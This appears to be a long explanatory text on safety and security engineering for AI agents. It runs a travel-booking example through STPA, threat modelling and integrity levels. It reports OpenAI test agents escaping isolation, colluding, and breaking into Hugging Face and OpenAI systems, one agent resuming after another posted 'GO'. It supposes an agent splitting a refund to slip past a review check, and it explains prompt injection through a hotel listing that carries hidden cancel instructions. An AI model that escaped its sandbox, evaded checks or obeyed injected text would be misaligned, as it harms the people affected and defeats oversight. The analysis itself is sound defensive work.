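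|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander | yes | no | spacecraft lost |
| English batch reactor | yes | no | reactor contents released |
| Plant that releases toxins | yes, by assumption | yes | people and environment exposed |
| Fail-safe signal without power | no | no | none |

Only the third row describes a reliable system that is unsafe. A critic would dispute this row first, arguing that a chemical plant is supposed to make chemicals without poisoning its neighbours.

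### Requirements and constraints

Leveson distinguishes a system's requirements, which come from its mission, from its constraints, which limit how it may achieve that mission. A chemical plant's mission is to produce chemicals, and "do not expose bystanders to toxins" is a constraint on how it does so. In some systems, such as air traffic control, safety is part of the mission.

The distinction helps explain why the two goals can conflict. The surest way to satisfy a constraint is often to do nothing. A country that builds no nuclear bomb will never detonate one by accident. If it does build one, the most effective protections against accidental detonation also make the bomb less likely to work when someone intends to use it. Air traffic controllers can handle more aircraft by letting them fly closer together, but this reduces the safety margin. Even strengthening a component can create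 this conflict, since a pressure tank that bursts at a higher pressure will burst less often but may do more damage when it does.

Safety constraints can also conflict. The doors of an automated train must stay closed unless the train has stopped at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency. Engineers have to decide which constraint takes priority and how the train will detect an emergency.

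The conflict is easy to exaggerate, however. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, argues that preventing accidents usually raises productivity, because accidents are disruptive and operators can concentrate on efficiency when they don't have to worry about causing a tragedy. She gives no figures there, but the claim is compatible with her earlier examples, since a protection that slows a plant down today may still pay for itself over ten years.

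For the travel agent, the requirement is to settle customers' requests, and one constraint is that no traveller should lose a bed for the night without a replacement. An agent that refused every cancellation would satisfy this constraint but be nearly useless. Stopping is also not always safe. Leveson observes that a nuclear plant can rely on shutdown as a main safety measure, but an aircraft in flight often cannot. Similarly, the travel agent can safely stop before it cancels a flight, but if it stops after cancelling the old flight and before buying the new one, it leaves the customer at the airport without a ticket.

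### How much of the dispute is about words

A critic could reply that the toxic plant looks reliable only because its specification is incomplete. If the specification included every safety constraint, every unsafe act would be a failure by definition, and a perfectly reliable system would be safe. On this view, Leveson has shown only that a system can meet a bad specification and cause harm, which no reliability engineer would deny.

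The 2004 taxonomy of Avizienis and colleagues supports the critic on this point because it judges failure by the intended function, as with the sale tickets that the travel company's rules left out. The lander's software was meant to keep the engines running until touchdown, so by this taxonomy it failed, and the fault was in its requirements. Leveson also describes failure as not performing an intended function, but she defines the intended function by the component's requirements, so in her terms the software did not fail. Both accounts place the mistake in the software's requirements. Leveson also writes in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that flawed requirements are the usual cause of software-related accidents, which brings the two positions even closer.

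So the disagreement over whether the lander's software "failed" is largely about what the word means. Part of Leveson's claim still holds despite the critic's reply, because even with a complete specification, a system can be safe without being highly reliable. For example, the railway signal that turns red when it loses power has failed, but nobody is hurt.

A failure rate also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Suppose one agent gets 10 requests in 1,000 wrong, and each time a refund arrives a week late. Another gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, but each time it leaves a traveller stranded. At 1,000 requests a day, the second agent strands about one traveller a day. Some researchers use "safety" to mean a limit on the severity of failures. That definition would distinguish the two agents, but it would still miss harm that nobody had classed as a failure.

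The most important difficulty is that engineers don't have the critic's complete specification when they need it. Leveson quotes an Air Force account of a missile silo whose elevator had counterweights designed only for raising a fuelled missile to the surface. The missing requirement was easy to state in hindsight, but nobody had considered that, outside a war, the crew would have to bring the fuelled missile back down. On the first attempt, the drive mechanism held for all but the last five feet, then the missile dropped and destroyed the silo.

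The travel company could try to avoid the problem by adding "the agent must cause no unacceptable harm" to its specification. Every harmful act would then be a failure, but testers could not check for it until someone had worked out which situations lead to harm. Working that out is likely to be harder for systems that use machine learning. Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, notes that classical machinery safety standards assume engineers have fully specified a system's behaviour at design time, which is hard to do for a robot or an agent controlled by a learned model.

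Leveson's conclusion about methods is therefore stronger than her conclusion about definitions. FMEA works from a list of failure modes, so it gives an analyst no reason to examine a part that meets its requirements. She qualifies her criticism of fault trees, calling them inadequate if they focus on component failure. A fault tree can also include normal events. An analyst could have put "legs produce a signal when they unfold" under an AND gate with "software is already listening for touchdown". The tree would have been correct, but the analyst would first have had to think of the combination.

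### The dispute over high-reliability organisations

A similar argument has taken place about organisations. Researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work with few disasters, including two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grid managers and firefighting teams, and called them high-reliability organisations. They attributed the good record to agreement that safety and performance were both goals, to training that lets junior staff act on their own in a crisis, and to learning from near misses. They also stressed redundancy, such as having several people make the same check.

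*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) objects that these organisations had an unusually manageable task. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct a controller's mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone flights in bad weather. NASA, by contrast, had to launch the Space Shuttle under pressure from Congress and its own schedule, with thousands of waivers for potential problems it had not fully resolved. Advice to put safety first does not specify how much risk such an organisation should accept.

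They also argue that people can each do their job reliably and still cause a disaster together. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The berth did not suit the ship, so the crew had filled the forward tanks to lower the bow. The first officer had left the car deck early to keep to the schedule, which was common practice. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light for them. Leveson, following the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, writes that the people responsible for the ship, the harbour and the timetable each made sensible decisions given the information they had. The case is less clear-cut than the lander because the crewman who was supposed to close the doors was asleep in his cabin. His failure alone does not explain the disaster, though, since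 a sister ship had once made the same crossing with its doors open and arrived without incident.

Much of this dispute is again about what "reliable" means. When an operator breaks a rule to prevent an accident, high-reliability researchers count that as reliable behaviour, while Dulac and colleagues call it "unreliable but safe". One definition in the field identifies high-reliability organisations by how often they could have had a catastrophe and did not, which makes it almost a tautology that they are safe. It is still unclear whether their habits would help an organisation whose parts affect each other quickly and in ways that nobody fully understands. Dulac and colleagues give reasons to doubt it, but they have little direct evidence. They looked for statistics comparing accidents on aircraft carriers in peace and in war, which would have been a useful test, but could not find any such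 statistics.

The argument continued in January 2026, when MIT published a white paper by Leveson that contrasts her systems approach with high-reliability practices in healthcare and other complex systems. The paper credits the systems approach with significantly lower accident rates in industries such as aviation, and describes how the same approach could reduce harm to patients.

### How System-Theoretic Process Analysis works

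If the specification will always be missing some constraints, engineers need a way to search for them. Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats an accident as a control problem, in which something that should have kept the system within its constraints did not. The analyst identifies who or what controls each process and how that controller could make the system unsafe even when no part has broken.

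The first step is to list losses and hazards. For the travel company, one loss is "a traveller comes to harm" and another is "the company pays money it does not owe". A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in bad enough outside conditions. "A traveller has no room for tonight" is a hazard because, although some travellers will have friends nearby, others will be alone in a strange city at midnight and could come to harm. Engineers then restate the hazard as a constraint: the system must not leave a traveller without a room for tonight.

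Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. At the travel company, a manager sets the refund rules and can pause the agent. The agent sends commands to the booking and payment tools. The agent receives booking records and customers' messages, and the manager receives a summary each morning.

Dulac and colleagues explain that every controller, human or automated, needs a model of the process it controls. An accident can happen when this model does not match the real state of the process. The lander's software had a simple model, in which a signal from the legs meant that the spacecraft had landed. A language-model agent's model of its process is harder to inspect, because it depends on the text the agent is working from and on what the language model learned in training.

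The third step is to take each command, or control action, and ask how it could be unsafe. There are four kinds of unsafe control action, shown here for the command "cancel hotel room":

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command is hazardous | a hotel has closed after a fire, and the agent leaves the booking in place, so nobody looks for another room |
| Giving the command is hazardous | the agent cancels a room that a traveller still needs, because a relative who is entitled to cancel it asks |
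| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | the agent cancels the old room before it has secured a new one |
| The command stops too soon or continues too long | the agent is cancelling rooms because of a strike and continues after the strike is over |

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a paper on systems that use machine learning, breaks the same questions into six: whether an action could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. The exact list matters less than asking every question about every command, including those that seem harmless.

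Finally, the analyst looks for causal scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might not have the intended effect. The cause can be a broken component, but it can also be late feedback, a wrong assumption or conflicting instructions.

### A stranded traveller and no failed part

Suppose a traveller's flight lands late, and at 11 p.m. she asks the agent to move her from a city-centre hotel to one near the airport. Her room cost £220 and she can cancel it for free until midnight. The company's procedure is to cancel the old room, refund the money and use it to book the new one, so that the company never pays for two rooms at once. The agent checks that the airport hotel has a room, cancels the old one and issues the refund.

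The company's refund check holds every refund above £200 until an employee can review it in the morning. Without that money, the agent cannot book the new room. By the time the agent tries to restore the old booking, the first hotel has given that room to someone else.

The booking tool cancelled the right room, the check held a large refund and the agent followed its procedure. An FMEA worksheet would include a row for a check that approves a wrong refund, and perhaps one for a check that stops working. It would have no row for a check that holds a £220 refund, because the check is meant to hold large refunds. An experienced analyst might still notice the problem, but nothing in the worksheet would prompt them to look for it. An analyst using STPA would find it by asking whether actions could happen in the wrong order.

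The causal scenarios suggest several remedies. The payment tool may return "refund accepted" when the refund has only joined a queue, so the agent proceeds as if the money were available. The booking record may not show that the traveller has already left home. The rule to cancel first may come from a manager who was thinking about cost and had never seen a change made at night. Clearer wording in the tool's reply would help in the first scenario, but booking the new room before cancelling the old one is more robust. This is the same kind of repair as opening the water valve before the catalyst valve. However, the company will sometimes pay for two rooms when the cancellation fails.

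The manager can pause the agent, but that does not help here because the summary arrives the next morning. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) considers unsafe timing and duration especially hard to manage with AI because an AI system can act much faster than the people who supervise it. It also extends Leveson's point about components to AI systems, each of which might operate exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard.

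### STPA applied to agents that use tools

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies an adapted form of STPA to an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The agent has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. In the paper's example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. With the user's agreement, the agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague about the change. The email reveals the appointment, even though no attacker was involved and every tool worked correctly.

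To anticipate such cases, the researchers listed everyone the agent affects, including the other people invited to a meeting. They asked what each person values and how that person could lose it. For example, a user who values privacy could lose it through a leak, and a colleague who values timely news could receive it late. They then looked for behaviour that would cause each loss and derived two requirements: notification emails must not contain private information unless the user allows it, and the agent must promptly tell all attendees about a change. Their published example does not go through the four kinds of unsafe control action, so it tests the approach more than the full method.

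A language model might not follow a requirement written in ordinary language, so Doshi and colleagues rewrote the two requirements as rules about tool calls that a separate program could check. They argue that screening the emails with another model mainly improves reliability, because it catches more leaks but can't guarantee catching all of them. For medical records, even a rare leak may be unacceptable.

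The rules were tested on a small formal model of the agent, with software that searches every possible run up to a set length. Without the rules, the software quickly found runs in which private data went out by email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the attendees.

This result is encouraging but limited. The search covered a simplified model, and the researchers had not yet built the program that would check a real agent's calls. The rules also depend on correct labels. If someone labels the medical appointment "public", the agent can send the email without breaking any rule. A strict rule can also prevent the agent from doing its job. One option the researchers mention is to block all emails after the agent has listed the user's events. If the agent has to list events to find a conflict, it could then never tell anyone about the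 change, which violates the second requirement.

The agent is deliberately narrow, because precise safety requirements are difficult to state for a general-purpose one. STPA can help find missing constraints, but it requires a reasonably clear idea of what the system will do.

Other researchers have applied the method to larger systems around an agent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to an imagined AI company, reconstructed from public documents, whose staff use coding agents. One general finding is that delays in monitoring can make an otherwise valid intervention ineffective, much like the travel manager's pause button. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety analysis itself. One hazard it identifies is that a tool emails a finished report with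 unresolved errors.

### Whether STPA finds more than older methods

Leveson and her colleagues report several cases in which STPA identified possible causes of accidents. In Leveson's account of an American missile defence system, analysts used STPA to look for ways a missile could launch by accident. They found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of the scenarios, all the components were operating as intended. She says that fault trees could not have found these scenarios, but she does not report a team that tried. She also describes a comparison of the two methods, made with Japan's space agency, JAXA, on an unmanned cargo spacecraft. It lists which possible causes of an accident both methods identified and which only STPA identified.

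The most informative comparison is a blind study from 2022, which MIT lists among publications on STPA. Two independent expert teams analysed the same industrial system, one with STPA and the other with HAZOP, which the chemical industry commonly uses to look for dangerous deviations in a process. The system had real flaws that had already caused an incident, but neither team knew about them, so the study avoids the hindsight that makes many accident analyses look convincing. The STPA team identified hazardous behaviour by people and automation that the HAZOP team missed, and made recommendations that would have prevented the incident. But because only one team used each method, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the method and how much from the people.

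Regulators have also tried STPA. In a 2021 project at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, staff used it to find real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked, and considered it a suitable complement to existing work. A 2024 report describes how experts from aviation authorities in several countries evaluated its benefits and limitations. John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, co-wrote both reports and the blind study. The results may still be right, but a comparison by people with no stake in the method would be more persuasive.

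Finding more scenarios does not necessarily prevent more accidents. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. Somebody has to read them all and decide which ones matter. STPA does not produce probabilities for ranking them, whereas the travel company's fault tree for wrong refunds showed that duplicate payments caused only 2% of the total. Results also vary between analysts. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other people using the same documents would have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They excluded FMEA and fault trees at the start because those methods focus on component failure, so their study does not show how much the older methods would have found.

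None of these comparisons involved an AI agent, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats it as an open question whether Leveson's approach is also useful for AI systems. The blind study would be a good model for testing this. Researchers could choose an agent that has already caused harm, give several teams per method its design but not the incident reports, and count how many of the real causes each team identifies. They would also need to record how many hours each team spent and how many of the team's other warnings turned out to matter.

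## Security as protection against deliberate action

Security deals with people who want a bad outcome, or who want something else and don't mind causing one. The stranded traveller's case was different, because nobody wanted her to lose her hotel room. Security covers confidentiality, integrity, and availability for authorised actions. An agent that answers at any hour and keeps every record intact is still insecure if it follows instructions from a thief with a stolen password.

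Security and safety are defined differently. A relative who is entitled to cancel a traveller's hotel room can leave the traveller without a bed, which is harm without a security breach. An employee who looks up a neighbour's holiday booking out of curiosity breaches confidentiality, usually without harming anyone.

Avizienis and colleagues define an intruder as a malicious person or system that tries to exceed its authority. Intruders usually need a vulnerability, an internal fault that allows something outside to harm the system. The line of code that misreads dates in the travel company's booking tool is one example. It first cost the company £300 by accident, but a customer who notices the mistake can deliberately book flights for dates such as 8 July, cancel three days before departure and collect full refunds. The fault and its repair are the same, but the company can no longer estimate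 its losses from how often such dates occur in ordinary bookings.

### Why a failure rate does not predict an attack

Suppose one unusual wording always makes the agent pay an undeserved refund of £300, and one ordinary request in a million happens to contain it. At 1,000 requests a day, the wording appears about once in three years. If the company tests 30,000 requests from real traffic, it has a 97% chance of missing the wording, and its claim of fewer than 1 wrong refund in 10,000 may well be true. Then a fraudster discovers the wording and sends it 50 times a day. Nearly 5% of all requests now end in a wrong refund, which costs the company £15,000 a day.

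Let q(x) be the share of requests that take the form x, and f(x) the probability that the agent fails on that form. The overall failure rate is

p = Σ q(x) f(x)

Testers who sample real traffic estimate p for the q that ordinary customers produce. An attacker chooses a different q and can send only the form with the highest f. p then equals the maximum of f(x), which is 1 in this example. Testers can learn almost nothing about that maximum from a random sample when it occurs on one input in a million.

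An attacker can find such an input much faster than random trial would. Suppose the failure requires twenty yes-or-no features of a message to be exactly right. About one random message in a million has all twenty right, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. But someone who changes one feature at a time, and can tell from the agent's reply whether the change helped, needs only about twenty attempts. Real replies are less informative, so a real search would take longer, but still far less time than a random one.

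Attackers can also exploit random failures. If a check misses a bad request 1% of the time by chance, a fraudster who sends the same request 300 times has a 95% chance of getting it through at least once.

Because of this, security engineers often describe an attack by the resources the attacker would need. They can draw an attack tree, which is like a fault tree with the attacker's goal at the top. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, note that fault trees often focus on probabilities, while attack trees also consider cost, effort and skill. The two trees also treat an OR gate differently. Suppose three routes to a fraudulent refund have success probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If they were independent accidents, the probability of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. An attack tree gives 0.3, because it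 assumes the attacker picks the best route. That figure is right for an attacker with a single attempt, but too low for one who can try all three in turn.

### Threat modelling

Threat modelling is the security counterpart of hazard analysis. Engineers draw the system and the paths that data take through it. They mark each point where data arrive from someone they do not control, and ask what a hostile person could do there. Many use STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft that covers impersonation, tampering, denying one's own actions, disclosure of information, denial of service and gaining extra privileges. They then decide which threats to block, which to make harder to carry out and which to accept.

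Part of a threat model for the travel company might look like this:

| Who | Aim | What they control | What they might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | money | the wording of requests and the choice of bookings | try different wordings until the agent pays |
| A traveller's former partner | to find out where she is staying | her birthday and an old email account | pass the identity check and ask for the itinerary |
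| Dishonest hotel | more guests | the text of its own listing | add text that influences the agent |
| Employee | a favour for a friend | the refund limit | raise the limit for an hour |

Hazard analysis starts with what must not happen and how the system could bring it about, while threat modelling usually starts with who might want to misuse the system and what they can reach. Each can miss problems that the other would find. A threat model might never include the agent cancelling one hotel room before securing another, because nobody gains from it. A hazard analysis that considers only travel disruption could miss the former partner, who gets a prompt and accurate answer from an agent that appears to be working well. The two methods differ less in practice, since some threat models start from a list of things worth protecting, which resembles a list of losses.

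*Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) explains that hazards identified in a safety assessment help security engineers set priorities, and that security findings can change how much confidence a safety assessment deserves. For example, engineers might argue that a train's doors are safe because a sensor reports when the train has stopped. That argument is weaker once someone shows that an outsider can forge the sensor's signal.

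### Where safety and security conflict

The standard example of a conflict between safety and security is a door lock, which keeps burglars out but can trap people in a fire. A lock that opens automatically when the fire alarm sounds lets people escape, but a burglar can also open it by setting off the alarm. Kolb and colleagues mention this trick as a common way for attackers to exploit a safety measure.

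Engineers can sometimes avoid the conflict by specifying what each requirement protects. *In my Wish List, an Automated Tool for Fail-Secure Design Analysis* (2014) considers electromagnetic locks in a power cut. A lock that opens without power is fail-safe, and one that stays shut is fail-secure. A building can be both if the office doors open, so that employees can escape, while the safes holding secret documents stay shut.

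This is harder for the travel company, because the same control often serves both purposes. If the agent locks an account after three failed identity checks, it stops the former partner from guessing. But anyone who knows a traveller's email address can then fail three checks on purpose and lock her out at midnight, when she needs a room. Kolb and colleagues give a similar medical example, in which passwords protect patients' data but slow down staff in an emergency.

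Conflict is one of four relationships between safety and security in their survey, which takes the list from earlier work by Kriaa and colleagues. A safety or security measure can also strengthen the other property, as when a limit on cancellations per hour restrains both a faulty agent and a vandal. One requirement can depend on another. For example, a rule against cancelling a traveller's only room gives little protection if an intruder can alter the booking records. Some safety and security measures have no effect on each other.

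Conflicts can also appear after an incident. In a case study in *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022), one team wants to repair a faulty server remotely, but the security team's response blocks remote access. The paper compares this to a Facebook outage in which, by its account, a security response prevented remote repair and engineers needed physical access. The paper describes the repair as a safety measure, but in the terms used here it restores availability, which is part of security. The example therefore also shows that the components of security can conflict with one another.

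Security patches create a slower conflict with safety, because any update can make earlier safety evidence out of date. If the company installs each patch immediately, it runs a version that nobody has tested for safety, but if it spends a month testing first, attackers have that month to exploit a vulnerability that the patch may have made public. If engineers can show that a patch doesn't affect the functions safety depends on, they can shorten the delay by repeating only the relevant tests. This is easier to show for a separate login page than for a language model, where one update can affect responses to every kind of request.

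### Separate processes or one joint analysis

The car industry has separate standards for functional safety (ISO 26262) and cybersecurity (ISO/SAE 21434). Each has its own analysis, and the two teams are expected to share information. The safety team can explain which functions could injure someone, and the security team can report which threats could reach those functions. IEC TR 63069, a technical report on industrial plants, also treats safety and security as separate disciplines. Broadly, safety engineers may assume that the security measures around their equipment work, security engineers have to justify that assumption, and both check that their measures are compatible.

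This arrangement is practical because the two jobs require different skills and move at different speeds. The hazards of a brake change little from year to year, while a newly published vulnerability can change a threat assessment overnight. Security teams may also need to keep an unrepaired weakness secret. Separate processes let each team update its evidence without waiting for the other. But people only pass on what they recognise as relevant. A security engineer who adds the lockout after three failed checks may not think of the traveller at midnight, and so may never tell the safety team about the lockout.

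Joint analysis is meant to find such interactions directly. In 2013, Young and Leveson proposed STPA-Sec, which extends STPA to security. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) summarises their argument that security, like safety, is a property of the whole system. For the travel company, analysts could keep the same losses and unsafe commands, such as cancelling a room too early, and add hostile causes to the scenarios, such as a forged message from the hotel. The paper also describes a later method by Pereira and colleagues that combines STPA with a NIST security framework and automatically checks pairs of safety and security constraints for conflicts.

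The argument for using joint methods is stronger than the evidence that they are sufficient. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) cites a real automotive case in which STPA-Sec was most useful during concept development but could not meet all the assurance requirements alone. Kolb and colleagues compared fourteen methods for modelling safety and security together. Most extended fault trees and attack trees, and none added a new way to represent how the two properties interact or to measure the trade-off between them. They concluded that this interaction is "still ill-understood".

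One method in the survey puts failures and attacks into the same tree, which lets engineers use their existing software but not study the trade-off between the two. The method's developers argued that an attack is very unlikely to cause harm if it also needs several rare, independent events. Kolb and colleagues reply that this is true of any event. An attacker can also wait for the rare events or cause them, in which case they are no longer independent of the attack.

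For a company with one agent, a reasonable compromise is to agree on a single list of losses, review every new measure for its effect on both properties, and leave detailed testing to separate specialists. The joint review matters most early in the design, because a conflict found after both teams have finished may force one of them to undo expensive work.

### Prompt injection

AI agents make it harder to tell accidents from attacks. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in data that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. The dishonest hotel in the threat model could add an instruction to its listing for any AI agent to cancel the customer's other reservations. The customer only asked the agent to compare three hotels, so she never sees the instruction.

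This works because the company's instructions, the customer's request and the hotel's listing all reach the language model as one sequence of text. Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A well-written booking database, for example, treats whatever a customer types in the "name" field as a name, even if it looks like a command. A language model has no equally strict separation. Developers can train it to prioritize the company's instructions, which makes attacks harder but does not guarantee that the model will ignore commands from other sources.

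Accidents can also happen through the same channel. Suppose an honest hotel closes a wing for repairs and leaves a note for its staff in the booking record that reads "cancel these rooms and move everyone to the annexe". The agent reads the note and cancels the rooms. Avizienis and colleagues would class the hidden sentence as a malicious fault and the misplaced note as a non-malicious one. Both involve the same vulnerability, and the agent's log might look the same in both cases.

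One repair can therefore serve both purposes. If a separate program requires the customer's confirmation before any cancellation, it doesn't matter who wrote the text or why. Doshi and colleagues' rules for their calendar agent have the same advantage, because they apply to the tool call whatever the reason for it.

It is harder to use the same tests for the accidental and hostile versions. The company can estimate how often misplaced notes occur by sampling its booking records. To assess the hostile version, it has to ask skilled people to attack the agent, and then report how long they tried, what they knew and what they achieved. If they fail after two weeks, the company knows that two weeks of such work was not enough, but it has no failure rate to multiply by the number of bookings.

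### What the Princeton reliability measures leave out

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) measured the reliability of 15 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested the models under "natural variation and incidental faults" and chose not to evaluate adversarial attacks. For example, they reworded each task in five ways and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

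Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) explains part of the team's reasoning. NIST had asked for advice on the security of AI agents and named three kinds of risk: attacks, deliberately planted backdoors, and threats from uncompromised models. The researchers addressed the third because they expected most other replies to concentrate on the first two, so the exclusion looks largely like a division of labour.

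Measuring resistance to attack separately from the handling of rewordings and tool failures also makes the results easier to interpret. Other researchers can repeat the same rewordings and tool failures on a new model and compare the results. A score for resistance to attack depends on who attacked and how much time they had, and it can become outdated when someone publishes a new attack technique, even if the agent hasn't changed.

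An agent can score well on reliability and still have a serious vulnerability. Testing an agent with five natural rewordings shows how it copes with ordinary customers, but a fraudster looks for the one wording that works. An agent that obeys every hidden instruction would even look consistent, because it does the same thing each time. Rabanser and colleagues warn that high reliability scores do not guarantee safe behaviour.

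The boundary is not completely clear in their own work either. They mention prompt injection as a robustness problem, and their customer-service tests check whether agents verify identity and resist attempts to get around company policy. A customer who tries to get around a refund policy is already a mild adversary. The reply to NIST treats inconsistency itself as a security vulnerability, using the example of an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts. If each attempt has an independent 60% chance of success, a customer who asks three times has a 94% chance of getting the refund. The company can measure the 60% rate without an attacker, but it has to consider what an attacker would do to see that this rate makes a refund almost certain.

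### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It had intended most of the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, shared what they found and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

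The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. With about 1,300 transcripts to read, they relied heavily on AI agents, which METR warns were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

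This incident is difficult to place in the 2004 taxonomy, which first separates human-made faults by objective. Malicious faults are introduced to cause harm. The taxonomy divides only non-malicious faults by intent, into mistakes that people make without being aware of them and deliberate actions that turn out to be bad decisions.

On the available evidence, the agents were trying to pass the test. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI names attempts to look up solutions as a primary driver. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked. In its AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% were mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30% were mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records.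 METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail and considers the two motives hard to separate. Neither OpenAI's account nor METR's suggests that the agents aimed to harm Hugging Face.

That would make the fault non-malicious. But Avizienis and colleagues list access to confidential information among the goals of malicious faults, and the agents sought and obtained such access. We call a burglary malicious even if the burglar only wants money and has no particular wish to harm the householder. The classification depends on whether "objective" means the final aim or the steps taken to reach it. This rarely matters with human intruders, because someone who breaks into a company for profit usually knows that the company will suffer.

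Intent is no easier to determine. METR scanned samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often wrote that their own or other agents' actions were not an intended part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated over unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The message resembles a prompt injection, except that it came from an agent that was also trying to pass the test.

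These actions look deliberate, though the samples were small and a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision. But they fit poorly with the taxonomy's description of a deliberate, non-malicious fault during operation, in which an operator is trying to deal with an unforeseen situation or breaks a procedure without realising what damage could follow. Some of the agents, however, had written about the ethical problem before they went ahead.

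The taxonomy also defines these categories by the objectives and intentions of the people who develop or interact with the system. OpenAI says "no human directed" the agents' actions. Human faults contributed, though, and those are much easier to classify. Some of the tasks were impossible, which was a mistake because the benchmark's developers had not intended it. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI's decision to run the tests without all the safeguards that protect its public products was deliberate but not malicious, because OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do. In later tests, by OpenAI's own measurement, its production software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

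The answer also depends on where the system boundary is drawn. For Hugging Face, the event was an intrusion from outside, and its engineers had to block the agents' access whatever the motive. For OpenAI, it was a failure of the system it was testing and of the barriers around that system. OpenAI had tested those barriers, but the agents combined previously unknown vulnerabilities. A barrier that stops a program from getting out by accident may not have been tested against one that searches for a way out and shares what it finds with others. The calculation for an adaptive attacker therefore applies even when no person is attacking.

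The travel company should include the agent in its threat model. The refund check holds any payment above £200 for review. An agent trained to complete requests might split a £300 refund into two payments of £150, and the check would pass both. The company can apply the £200 limit to the total refunded on each booking instead, without having to decide whether the split is malice, a mistake or something the taxonomy doesn't name. This would also stop a dishonest customer who asks for the money in two halves.

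## Integrity levels and the division of a safety target

The travel company might put other protections around its agent besides a refund limit, and someone has to decide how dependable each one needs to be. Industrial safety engineers first decide how often the whole system can be allowed to cause a particular harm. They then estimate how often that harm would happen without protection, and divide the necessary reduction among the protective functions. Each function gets an integrity level, a grade that sets how confident engineers need to be that it will work.

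Engineers can compare the target with measured failure rates for hardware, but usually not for software, so the integrity level instead determines how people must develop and check the program. Relying on these requirements in place of measurement is questionable even for ordinary programs, and it is harder to defend for trained models.

### From a tolerable risk to one function's target

Many of these schemes derive from IEC 61508, a standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems first published in 1998. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains the standard's method with examples from process plants.

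The method starts with deciding how much risk to tolerate, which is uncomfortable because any limit above zero means accepting that someone may eventually be hurt. The offshore oil and gas industry often tolerates losing a main safety function, such as the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years. Several different events could cause that loss, so each one typically gets a limit ten times stricter. Meeting the limit may not be enough in Britain, where operators must reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning they can stop only when further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Ladkin (2008) notes that the British safety regulator uses IEC 61508 to judge whether operators have done this.

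Suppose the pressure in a storage tank rises dangerously 0.5 times a year, or once every two years, and the owner can tolerate a burst tank 0.001 times a year. A protective function closes the inlet valve when the pressure gets too high. The tank bursts only if the pressure rises and the function fails, so

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

The function may therefore fail on at most 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of demands, or 1 in 500. Engineers call the reciprocal, 500, the risk reduction factor.

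IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SIL). Intertek (2026) and Lundteigen give the same bands from the 2010 edition:

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
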